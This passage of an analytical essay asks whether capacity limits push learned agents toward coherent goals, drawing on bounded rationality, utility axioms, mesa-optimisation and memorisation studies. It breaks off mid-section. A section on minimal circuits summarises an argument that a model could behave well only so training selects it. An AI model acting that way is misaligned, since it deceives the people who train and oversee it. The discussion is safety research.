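# Capacity Limits as Sources of Coherent Goals in Learned Agents

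## Kinds of limit and kinds of coherence

A learned agent is a system that acts in an environment and whose behavior comes from training or experience, unlike a conventional program, which follows rules a programmer wrote. Examples include a neural network that has learned to play a video game from its score, a language model that books travel through a web browser, a rat in a maze and a person at work. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does, whether that rule is implemented as a printed list of instructions, a few million numerical weights or a brain. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as a mapping from states of the environment to probability distributions over actions, which allows for agents that act partly at random.

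Every learned agent works under capacity limits, meaning bounds on the storage, information, memory, computing time or output channels it can use. Such limits might push an agent towards acting on one stable set of goals, or they might equally leave it with habits, contradictions and forgotten aims. For example, a courier who cannot memorise a route for every pair of addresses in a city might remember only the destination and work out each turn from it. The shortage of memory would then have led the courier to organise each trip around a goal. But the courier could instead learn one long loop through the city and drive it every day regardless of the parcels, so that the destination no longer affects the route. A shortage of memory does not by itself determine which of these will happen. That may depend on how short memory is, how varied the deliveries are, and what one means by "coherent".

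### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Traditional economic theory assumed a chooser with ample knowledge, stable preferences and enough computational skill to find the best available action. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this chooser with one whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. His central idea was to treat an organism's own limits as part of the problem it faces. An animal's top speed and the amount it can calculate restrict its options just as a river does.

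This approach became known as bounded rationality. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed what the older model requires: knowledge of every alternative, knowledge of what follows from each, certainty about how one values those consequences now and later, and a single consistent measure for comparing them. He built his replacement on two ideas. An agent that does not start with a list of alternatives has to search for them. An agent that cannot compare them all can do what Simon called satisficing, which is to set an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough, and take the first option that meets it.

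Simon's example was the sale of a house, in which the owner must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. A satisficing owner who regards $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer at or above that price. Simon also worked out that an owner with full information would set each day's acceptance price at the amount they could expect from refusing and continuing optimally. For illustration, suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the owner must take whatever comes on day three. The day-three offer averages $15,000, so that is the right acceptance price on day two. Half of day two's offers exceed it, and those average $17,500. An owner who reaches day two can therefore expect $16,250, the midpoint of $17,500 and $15,000, which is the right acceptance price on day one.

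The calculation is easy only because the owner knows the distribution of offers. Simon suggested that an owner who doesn't know it starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in until one meets it, without calculating any probabilities. Accepting a good enough option can also greatly reduce the search needed in chess. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he cut the lines he had to examine in two test positions to fewer than 100.

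Satisficing differs from resource-rational analysis, a later approach that also accounts for an agent's limits. As Arumugam and colleagues describe that approach, the theorist looks for the best policy the agent's resources allow, whereas a satisficer may settle for one well short of it.

Simon had come to the subject through a case in which limited knowledge produced goals of a sort. In 1934 and 1935 he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two bodies seemed to agree on the programme's purpose, yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook remedy was to balance the marginal return on each activity, but neither man could do this because nobody could measure how much recreation an extra dollar bought. So each judged spending by a more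 immediate objective that he could observe. The public works head saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation head saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Simon's term for this is subgoal identification. Their lack of knowledge had left both officials with definite but conflicting goals.

### Six capacity limits

An agent may be rich in one resource and poor in another, so it matters which one is short.

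- Storage is the number of bits or parameters available to hold the policy. A warehouse robot with 2,000 bits for its instructions cannot record a separate move for each of 10,000 shelf positions.
- Instruction is how much a designer, or evolution, can specify about behaviour in advance. A genome of about three billion letters cannot list a response to every situation a person will meet.
- Information per decision is the number of bits about the present situation that can influence an action. A driver who glances at the dashboard may notice that a warning light is on without noticing which.
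- Deliberation time is the amount of computing an agent can do before it has to act. A chess player with ten seconds on the clock can examine only a few lines.
- A single output channel means that the agent can do one thing at a time, however many it has worked out. A hungry and thirsty animal cannot walk to the food and the water at once.
- Memory of the past is how much of its own history the agent can consult. A nurse starting the night shift knows about the day only what the handover note contains.

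Agents can often trade one of these for another. A chess program that searches ahead needs little storage but a lot of time, while one that reads its move from a stored list needs almost no time but an enormous amount of storage. It can also be hard to tell a limit from a plain error. The essay *Goal-directedness*, which tries to separate what an agent aims at from how well it performs, describes an imaginary chess program that stores a set of winning endgames but tracks its two knights as different pieces. When it reaches a stored position with the "wrong" knight on the board, it doesn't recognise the position. It has enough storage, but a mistaken belief about which positions count as the same stops it from using the stored win.

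### Three senses of coherence

"Coherent" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean consistency, where all the agent's choices fit one ranking of outcomes. Consistency is a property of behaviour, and any mechanism might produce it. "Coherent" can also mean that the agent has an internal goal, so that its mechanism includes a representation of a target, which it uses to select actions. A rough test for an internal goal is to change only that representation and see whether the behaviour shifts to the new target. The third meaning is persistence, where the agent keeps the same aim over time and under distraction.

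A thermostat set to 20 degrees has all three kinds of coherence in a minimal form. Its switching fits a ranking in which temperatures closer to 20 are better. The position of its dial represents the target, and turning the dial redirects the behaviour. It will hold the same target for years. This takes only one comparison and one on-off switch, so coherence in a narrow enough world need not involve planning or thought.

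A lookup table is a policy that stores a separate action for every possible input and exploits no pattern among them. A chess table that listed a perfect move for every position would be consistent, since it would never give up a win for a draw, and its behaviour would be persistent, since it would keep playing for the win whatever the opponent tried. But it would have no internal goal, because no entry or group of entries would stand for checkmate. Someone who wanted it to play for a draw instead would have to rewrite it entry by entry, because no single setting would control what it plays for.

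Preferences can also persist without being consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a person comparing three cars. The person prefers the second to the first because speed stands out in that comparison, the third to the second because safety stands out, and the first to the third because beauty stands out. Suppose the person has thought about these preferences and gives the same three answers every year. The preferences are then stable, but no single ranking of the cars fits all three.

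Finally, an assistant might plan a holiday carefully, checking each flight and hotel against a budget, then be interrupted an hour later, abandon the trip and start sorting photographs. It had an internal goal in the full sense while it was planning, but it lacks persistence. Whether it also lacks consistency depends on how one describes the outcomes. Its choices over the day do not fit one ranking of holidays and photo albums, but they do fit a ranking in which holidays matter until eleven o'clock and albums matter afterwards. Redescribing outcomes to make choices look consistent is a general problem.

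Simon's house seller follows a single ranking of prices only while the seller's standard stays fixed. With the standard at $15,000, the seller takes $16,000 if it is offered before $25,000, and $25,000 if the order is reversed. These choices fit a coarse ranking with two grades, acceptable and unacceptable. But Simon expected the standard, or aspiration level, to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A seller who refuses a price in January and accepts it in March is not following a single ranking. The seller could instead keep the standard and search more widely for options, and Simon called an organism more persistent the more it relied on such search.

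### The expected utility axioms

The most exact account of consistency comes from decision theory. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent chooses as if maximising their expected value, the average weighted by probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the preferences for which such a function exists. Their theorem concerns choices among lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains roughly as follows.

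Completeness requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, the agent is indifferent between B and some gamble over A and C. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third prize, in the same proportion, does not change the agent's preference between them.

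An agent's preferences between gambles determine the numerical values of its utilities. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can set the value of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If the person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has the value 0.75. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when some utility function represents them, and that the function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, whether or not it calculates utilities, so the theorem also covers the chess table.

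The usual argument for obeying transitivity is the money pump. Our car buyer, who owns the first car, will swap it for the second, swap the second for the third, and then pay $100 to swap the third for the first. The buyer has agreed to every step and ends up with the original car and $100 less. Independence is harder to defend by appeal to what sensible people do. In the early 1950s, Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices, which the encyclopedia presents using a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 for certain, or $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain sum. In the second choice, the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500. Within each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so independence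 requires that they make no difference. People who choose this way have no utility function over the sums of money, and many of them see nothing irrational in their choices.

### Why any behaviour maximises some utility function

No single course of behaviour can violate these axioms unless somebody first fixes what counts as an outcome. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above every other. For any policy, we can define a utility function that awards one point each time the agent does what the policy prescribes after the history so far, and nothing once the agent departs from it. The policy then earns the maximum score, and any other course of action earns less. A machine that twitches forever maximises a utility function that rewards twitching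 in just that way. Likewise, the car buyer who pays $100 per cycle to end up where they started may prefer to do exactly that.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against the claim that a highly capable AI system must be goal-directed because it will obey the axioms. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this logic but holds that Shah missed an important connection between the axioms and goals. The logic does seem secure, so anyone who wants consistency to be a substantive claim has to restrict which utility functions count.

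MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, name two ways of doing so. One is to let the utility function range over things other than the agent's own actions, such as states of the world. The other is to penalise complicated utility functions. They take the first route and base their measure on prediction. They choose a target that the agent might be pursuing and, for each attainable level of success at it, find the most random policy that achieves that level. The agent's score is the accuracy with which the most predictive of these policies predicts its behaviour, minus the accuracy of blind guessing.

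Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. One that always turns left scores zero with respect to the cheese, but it would score the maximum with respect to its own movements, which is the triviality problem again.

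Limited agents also fail often, so the outcomes they reach can be a poor guide to their goals. *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "The wasp wants to be in the trap" predicts the outcome better than "the wasp wants sugar", but is surely false. By the same reasoning, a weak chess player who loses most games would seem to be trying to lose. The essay proposes explaining behaviour by a goal together with the constraints on the agent. In this case, the wasp wants sugar but cannot recognise traps. This is sensible, but with enough freedom to invent constraints, one can fit almost any goal to almost any behaviour, so the constraints need independent evidence.

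MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if researchers could reverse-engineer the algorithm in a neural network, they might be able to identify its goals in a way that holds up in new situations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It finds problems in both the behavioural and the mechanistic approach and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, a claim that an agent is consistent can still be meaningful relative to a stated set of outcomes, provided that the outcomes exclude the agent's own actions and that the ranking of outcomes is much simpler than the list of choices it explains.

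### Two ways of counting bits

The usual measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given behaviour. For a robot that can move in four directions on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, a lookup table needs 2 bits for each of the 1,024 squares, or 2,048 bits. A program that moves the robot towards a charging point needs about 210 bits, with 10 to specify the square and perhaps 200 for the instructions that compare positions and choose a step. The exact figure depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts all lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

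Most tables cannot be compressed like this. There are 2<sup>2,048</sup> possible tables for this robot and fewer than 2<sup>2,038</sup> programs shorter than 2,038 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. For a patternless table, a utility function that rewards each listed move is about as long as the table itself, so a penalty on complexity rules it out. The argument that short programs contain goals also starts from the gap between 210 bits and 2,048, but the program "always move left" is shorter than 210 bits and specifies no destination.

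Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable, such as an action, reveals about another, such as the situation. The mouse will serve again. Before it moves, an observer who cannot see the cheese faces an even chance of left or right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the 80% mouse has gone left, the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8, and the uncertainty that remains is

−0.8 log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 − 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

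The move has therefore revealed about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese reveals the full bit, and so does one that always runs away from it, since mutual information registers how far actions depend on the situation and has nothing to do with success. A mouse that always turns left reveals nothing. (The figure of 0.28 bits is the score of 0.19 from before in different units. The two agree here because this mouse goes left and right equally often overall.)

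Researchers who study limited information per decision treat the policy as a communication channel from situation to action and cap the mutual information between the two. The agent must then do as well as it can under that cap. Arumugam and colleagues report that studies of this kind commonly find that the best policies are more random when the cap is very low and approach the unrestricted optimum as it rises.

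Description length measures the whole rule, while mutual information measures each use of it, and the two can differ greatly. The robot's patternless table takes about 2,048 bits to store, but no single move can give more than 2 bits of information about where the robot is.

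## The argument that short programs contain goals

The program that steers the grid robot to its charger takes about 210 bits, while the table that does the same job takes 2,048. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses gaps of this kind to argue that training may produce neural networks with goals of their own. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through settings of a network's weights. If the resulting network also performs internal search, generating candidate actions or plans and scoring them against an objective, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and the objective its mesa-objective. A bottle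 cap is not an optimiser, because although its designer searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, the cap itself searches for nothing.

The argument is mainly about limited storage, and the coherence it promises is an internal goal. It has four premises.

1. Training rewards success across many varied situations.
2. Among successful policies, training favours those with short descriptions.
3. When the situations are varied enough, the shortest successful policy is an internal search.
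4. The objective of that search is simple, and there is only one.

Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons to think that training favours short policies. Programmers often add a penalty on the network's parameters, some network designs favour simple functions even without a penalty, and a network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently to perform well. Only the last of these is a capacity limit. They support the claim about search with the example of a maze. Turn-by-turn directions through one long maze take many bits to write down, whereas a program that solves any maze is fairly short. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver after seeing a single maze.

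The argument fails in some cases. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search adds nothing. A network trained to label random noise has no pattern to compress.

### A planner and a table in a small maze

For example, suppose a robot moves around a 10 by 10 grid with four possible moves and walls between some of the cells. A table that gives the move from each cell toward one destination takes 2 bits per cell, or 200 bits. Tables for ten destinations take 2,000 bits, and tables for all 100 take 20,000.

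A planner stores a map instead. There are 180 places in the grid where a wall could stand between two neighbouring cells, at one bit each, and the search code might take another 2,000 bits. That makes 2,180 bits for any number of destinations, so the planner is shorter than the tables when there are eleven or more. But it needs more computation to choose each move. Its search spreads outwards from the destination until it reaches the robot and may examine all 100 cells, whereas a table needs one lookup.

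The effect of a storage limit in this maze depends on how tight it is. With 20,000 bits or more, the robot can use either method. Between 2,180 and 20,000 bits, only the planner can serve all hundred destinations, so the limit favours search. Below 2,180 bits, the planner no longer fits, and the robot can only memorise routes to at most ten places.

For a robot with one destination, a bigger maze gives search little advantage over the table, because the map grows almost as fast as the table. In a grid *n* cells wide, the table takes 2*n*<sup>2</sup> bits and the map takes 2*n*<sup>2</sup> − 2*n*, so the map saves only 2*n* bits. The 2,000 bits of search code exceed that saving until the grid is about 1,000 cells wide. In the maze of Hubinger and colleagues, the solver receives the maze as an input and does not need to store it. Even then, a list of moves at 2 bits each is shorter than the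 search code unless the route is more than 1,000 moves long.

The destination in the grid example is also an input, which someone types in and can change for each trip. The shortage of storage has produced machinery for reaching any cell, with no preference among cells. During a trip the robot does have an internal goal, since changing the typed number redirects it. But it keeps no goal from one trip to the next, and no single ranking of the cells fits all its trips. One could say that it always has the goal of reaching whatever cell the input names, but only in the sense that a thermostat always has the goal of matching its dial.

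### A shortage of training

Hubinger and colleagues have a second argument for search, in which the scarce resource is training. Suppose training supplies *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. The environment has *N* versions, and each calls for a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of the training bits, and the rest has to be spread over all the versions. The optimisation that goes into each version is then

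(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and a search worth 20 bits to each version takes 600 to train. With 10 versions, the search reduces what each version gets from 100 bits to 60. With 100 versions, each gets 24 bits with the search and 10 without it. The two options are equal at 30 versions.

This is a toy model, as its inventors say, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that the versions have nothing in common. Real mazes have a lot in common. If one trained habit, such as backing out of dead ends, helps in every maze, training effort doesn't have to be divided by *N*, and search becomes worthwhile only with much more variety.

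### The agent structure problem

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of the mesa-optimisation paper, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. Dovetail, a research group that works on this question, describes the answer "probably yes" as a pre-formal conjecture on its page *Agent structure problem*. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) tried to describe what a theorem would look like. Altair uses "agent structure" to mean, roughly, a model of the world, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values used to choose among those outcomes.

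At each step, the environment sends the policy an observation, the policy updates its memory and acts, and the environment changes in response. Suppose we run every policy across a large class of environments for a fixed time, score each one, and discard those below some standard. The aim is to show that the remaining policies have agent structure, but a giant lookup table could always be among them.

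Altair addresses this by also putting an upper bound on description length. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. With only two possible observations per step, the twentieth step alone needs 2<sup>20</sup> rows, about a million. The bound excludes the table but may leave a shorter policy that behaves the same way by exploiting some pattern. If the bound is too tight, no policy performs well, so it must be loose enough to allow at least one real agent.

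The hoped-for theorem would give a minimum degree of agent structure for a policy, based on its length, how long it ran and how far it fell short of ideal performance. Altair does not yet call this a conjecture, because nobody has defined the degree of agent structure. Altair also leaves open that some policies might perform perfectly with none. For example, a robot that keeps its left hand on the wall always reaches the end of a maze without loops. If the maze has 100 connected cells, it has 99 openings between them, and the robot passes through each at most twice, so it arrives within 198 moves. This rule is far shorter than a planner and uses no map or search, but it would fail a test that demanded the shortest route. Whether the shortest successful policy is a search can therefore depend on how strictly one defines success.

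Winter Cross, a Dovetail fellow whose talk on the subject appears in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* (2026), proved a modest result connecting behaviour to structure. Cross considers a series of finite environments, each containing the one before, with a growing list of goals. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all starting points and goals, and its robustness is how fast that sum grows along the series. The policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads the goal, the starting point and the history so far as a string of symbols, changes state as it reads, and takes the action assigned to the state where it stops.

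The proof goes as follows.

- A lookup table lists finitely many inputs and gives one default action for everything else. It therefore mentions only finitely many combinations of goal and starting point.
- For every other combination it just repeats the default action. Its performance can exceed that of the constant policy, which always takes the default action, by at most a fixed amount.
- So a policy whose performance outgrows that of every constant policy cannot be a lookup table.
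- In such a policy at least two actions must each have infinitely many inputs leading to them. If only one did, the remaining inputs would form a finite list, and the policy would be a table after all.
- An automaton with finitely many states can handle infinitely many inputs only by returning to states it has already visited. Each of the two actions must therefore have a cycle, a loop that the automaton can go round any number of times before it stops at that action.

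Cross counts these as two distinct classifying cycles because they lead to different actions, though both can run through the same ring of states. A two-state automaton that switches state at every symbol takes one action on even-length inputs and another on odd-length inputs, and it has all the structure the theorem requires.

Having two such cycles is much weaker than having a goal. A machine that turns left when the last symbol is 1 and right when it is 0 also has them, but it represents no target and compares no plans. The theorem does establish that a policy with finite storage must exploit some pattern to keep succeeding in a world that grows without end. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches stronger conclusions about what success requires, but they concern world models and memory.

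### Small weights and short programs

Programmers commonly train neural networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This directly favors small weights, but programmers do not measure the length of any program. The compression argument therefore works only if networks with smaller weights also tend to have shorter descriptions.

In one kind of network, small weights correspond to short programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. For a function whose shortest program has *K* bits, the smallest total weight that can compute it is proportional to *K*/log<sub>2</sub> *K* when *K* is large. The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight carries information mainly through its position in the network, and specifying one position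 among many takes a logarithmic number of bits. A function with a program of a million bits would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights. So the network with the smallest weights that fits the data is close to the shortest program that fits it. This result describes the best possible setting of the weights and doesn't establish that training finds it. It also requires a network with loops and unlimited working space.

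In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) analysed residual networks, a common design in which data pass through each layer once. In these networks, keeping a certain weighted sum of the parameters small roughly amounts to finding a circuit with few elementary operations. If the smallest circuit for a task has 1,000 operations, the method guarantees only a circuit with at most about a million.

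A program needs only one copy of a loop, however often it runs, while a circuit needs a new copy for every round. Jacot points out that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs when the running time is much greater than the length of the program, and the maze planner is such a program. The longest route in the grid could take 99 moves, so the planner's search might need 99 rounds. If the repeated part takes 500 of the 2,000 bits, 99 copies take 49,500 bits. That is more than the 20,000 bits for all hundred tables, so search loses its advantage even on storage in a network without loops.

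A reader commenting on Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) made a similar objection, and added that training would have to form each copy separately because it adjusts the weights in each place independently. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, apply the same weights to every position in a text, but in parallel, so one pass cannot feed a result back through the same weights. The objection is weaker for a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, because each new word goes through the same weights as the last. Musat cites proofs that this kind of loop lets a transformer perform any computation.

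Many networks also have more parameters than training examples and can memorise large amounts of random data, so nothing seems to force them to compress. Hubinger responds by pointing to double descent. As networks grow, their errors on new data fall, rise again around the size at which the network can only just fit all its training data, and then fall a second time. Beyond that size every network fits the training data perfectly, so a better fit cannot explain the second fall. Hubinger attributes it to the training process's bias towards simple functions, because a larger network can implement more functions, including simpler ones that fit the data. He doubts that a larger network's weights have a shorter description, because they contain so much noise, but he suspects that the function they implement does.

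If he is right, the preference for compressed policies persists when storage is plentiful. The compression argument would then still apply to large models, but their goals would not come from capacity limits.

The comments on the post contain several objections. Double descent does not appear if training stops as soon as performance on held-out data stops improving, which is common practice. "Simple" may also mean smooth rather than compressible. A wave that jumps between two values has a short description but is not smooth, while a gently wandering random curve is smooth but takes a long list of numbers to describe. Weight decay makes functions smoother without necessarily making them shorter to describe. Even if training does find compressible functions, and internal searches are compressible, the functions it finds need not include internal searches. This last objection seems to me the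 hardest to answer in theory, and experiments on what trained networks do are a better way to settle it.

### What search costs

Description length does not measure running time, so the shortest program for a task can be extremely slow. For example, a very short program can sort ten numbered cards by shuffling them until they are in order. This program is an internal search because it generates random candidates and accepts or rejects each one according to an objective. It takes 3,628,800 shuffles on average. A slightly longer program inserts each card into its place among those already sorted, which takes at most 45 comparisons and never involves considering a candidate ordering of the whole pack.

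A neural network usually has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and training optimizes how the network uses it. Steps used to generate and reject plans are unavailable for applying a larger collection of rules of thumb. If the maze robot can examine only ten cells before each move, its planner will often fail to reach a distant destination, and a few rules such as "leave this room by the north door" may work better. Hubinger and colleagues accept the general point. They expect a penalty on description length to favour internal search and a penalty on running time to discourage it, because more of the computation can be done in advance, during training.

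How much storage an agent saves by searching depends on the task. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed decision problems around 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. A small, shallow circuit can represent the rules of these problems, but finding the best action is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An agent short of storage would do well to store the rules and search, though a search that tries every combination of values for 30 variables must check about a billion of them. Feng and Zhong also constructed problems in which a small, shallow circuit can represent both the rules and the best policy, so search saves little or no storage, however varied the situations are.

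The objection is limited because a search need not be exhaustive. The robot can estimate the fewest moves to the destination by ignoring the walls and counting rows and columns. If it uses this estimate to try the most promising cells first, it may examine only a fraction of the grid. An internal goal also does not require search. The thermostat has a target temperature but does not search, so a shortage of computing may remove the search from a policy and leave the target in place.

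Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, considered the extreme case of limited computing, the smallest circuit that solves a problem. He asked whether it could contain what he called a daemon, a reasoner with its own aims that solves the problem only because doing so serves them. He suspected it could not. If part of the circuit works out whether to solve the problem, and the answer is always yes, replacing that part with a fixed yes gives a smaller circuit. He had no proof. The reasoning might be too entangled with the useful work for any efficient procedure to separate them, and the notion of a daemon was itself unclear.

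*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that they could be. Suppose that for a family of tasks, such as classifying an image based on some training examples, the smallest circuit first learns a model from the examples and then runs it. Suppose too that on one of these tasks the learned model is deceptive, behaving well only so that the learning process selects it. If the family is combined into a single task that begins by drawing one of its members at random, the smallest circuit for the combined task is the same learning circuit, and it runs the deceptive model when the task that produces it is drawn. A procedure that finds models quickly need not find small ones, so a limit on the size of the outer circuit does not impose the same limit on the models it learns.

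Readers asked why the smallest circuit would learn anything, when it could have the right policy for each task wired in. Hubinger replied that wired-in policies take more room with every added task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. This is the same argument as the grid calculation, with circuit size in place of bits. It works if the family of tasks is large enough and the tasks have no shortcuts. One reader still expected a collection of very good rules of thumb to beat learning. Another pointed out that the proof uses nothing specific to deception. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a family of tasks can go wrong in some way, so can the smallest circuit for a single task. It is still an assumption that the smallest circuit for some natural family does go wrong.

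### The objective inside the search

Even if training produces an internal search, that search needs an objective, and the last premise is that it will have a single, simple one. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search is enough to make coherent objectives likely, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

The grid example gives some reason to doubt this argument. Any cell takes 7 bits to store as a fixed destination, so a preference for short programs does not favour one cell over another. A second destination, with a rule for switching to it in the afternoon, might add 30 bits to a program of more than 2,000, so the pressure towards a single goal is slight. It would be stronger for an agent whose goals took up most of its storage.

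Success in training also doesn't determine which objective the search uses. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and neither is obviously longer to specify. The two objectives lead to different behavior only when the agent meets a blue door or a red object that is not a door.

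Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result about simplicity and goals. They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the agent's behaviour π completely looks for a pair with *p*(*R*) = π. Many pairs fit, and one possible way to look for the true one is to choose the simplest.

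The simplest pair of planner and reward that produces a policy π need not be a sensible one, because three absurd pairs are always among the simplest. In the first, the reward is always zero and the planner produces π whatever the reward. In the second, the agent is rewarded for doing whatever π prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third penalizes the agent for doing what π prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each absurd pair adds only a few instructions to that program.

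The goal can even be reversed by adding only a couple of minus signs to the description. For any planner *p*, define a planner −*p* that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same behaviour as *p* applied to *R*. A robot that wants to reach its charger and chooses the best moves behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid the charger and chooses the worst. Penalizing running time as well as length does not solve this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann show for two ways of combining the two measures.

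The theorem does not settle whether short programs perform search, because it concerns an observer who sees only behaviour, while the compression argument concerns the mechanism that produces that behaviour. It does imply that nobody can establish that an agent has a particular goal just by showing that its behaviour has a short description and that the goal would explain it.

Examining an agent's mechanism can help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a confident bet from Bob while holding a very strong hand. She may want his money, or she may want to please him by letting him win. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call on this hand, but someone reading the code can tell which Alice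 is trying to win, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning actually represents that chance. A trained network has no such labels, so an investigator has to work out what each part represents before inferring a goal from it.

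## How trained networks behave when capacity is short

According to the compression argument, a network short of storage will learn a general procedure instead of memorising, and that procedure will search for ways to reach a goal. Experiments have to check these steps separately, because a network can generalise without planning, and can plan without having a goal of its own. For example, a network that learns long division has a general procedure but does not plan. A route finder plans, but its user supplies the destination.

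### How much a language model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random sequences of tokens, the units in which such models read text. Random sequences have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits at 11 bits per token. The researchers measured memorisation as how many fewer bits it would take to write down the data with the trained model's help than without it. As they enlarged the dataset, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences.

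Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The amount depends on the type of network and the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter in another family of transformers that learned random labels. These are the amounts networks stored after training, so the true limits may be higher.

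Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text. As the amount of training text approached a model's capacity, the model got worse at predicting new text, but it improved rapidly once the training text exceeded that capacity. This is double descent again, produced by enlarging the dataset instead of the network. They suggest it may happen because a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages to save room. The ratio of data to capacity predicted when the improvement began, which is good evidence that scarce capacity caused it.

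By this measure even large language models are short of storage. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,000. Text can't be compressed by anything close to that factor, so the objection that networks have enough room to memorise all their data does not apply to this model. But the regularities that help a model predict text include spelling, grammar and recurring facts, and learning them does not require a goal.

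### From memorising tasks to learning them

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues studied when it appears. They created thousands of tasks from a standard collection of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. In one task, every scrambled 3 might be labelled 7. The network saw a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

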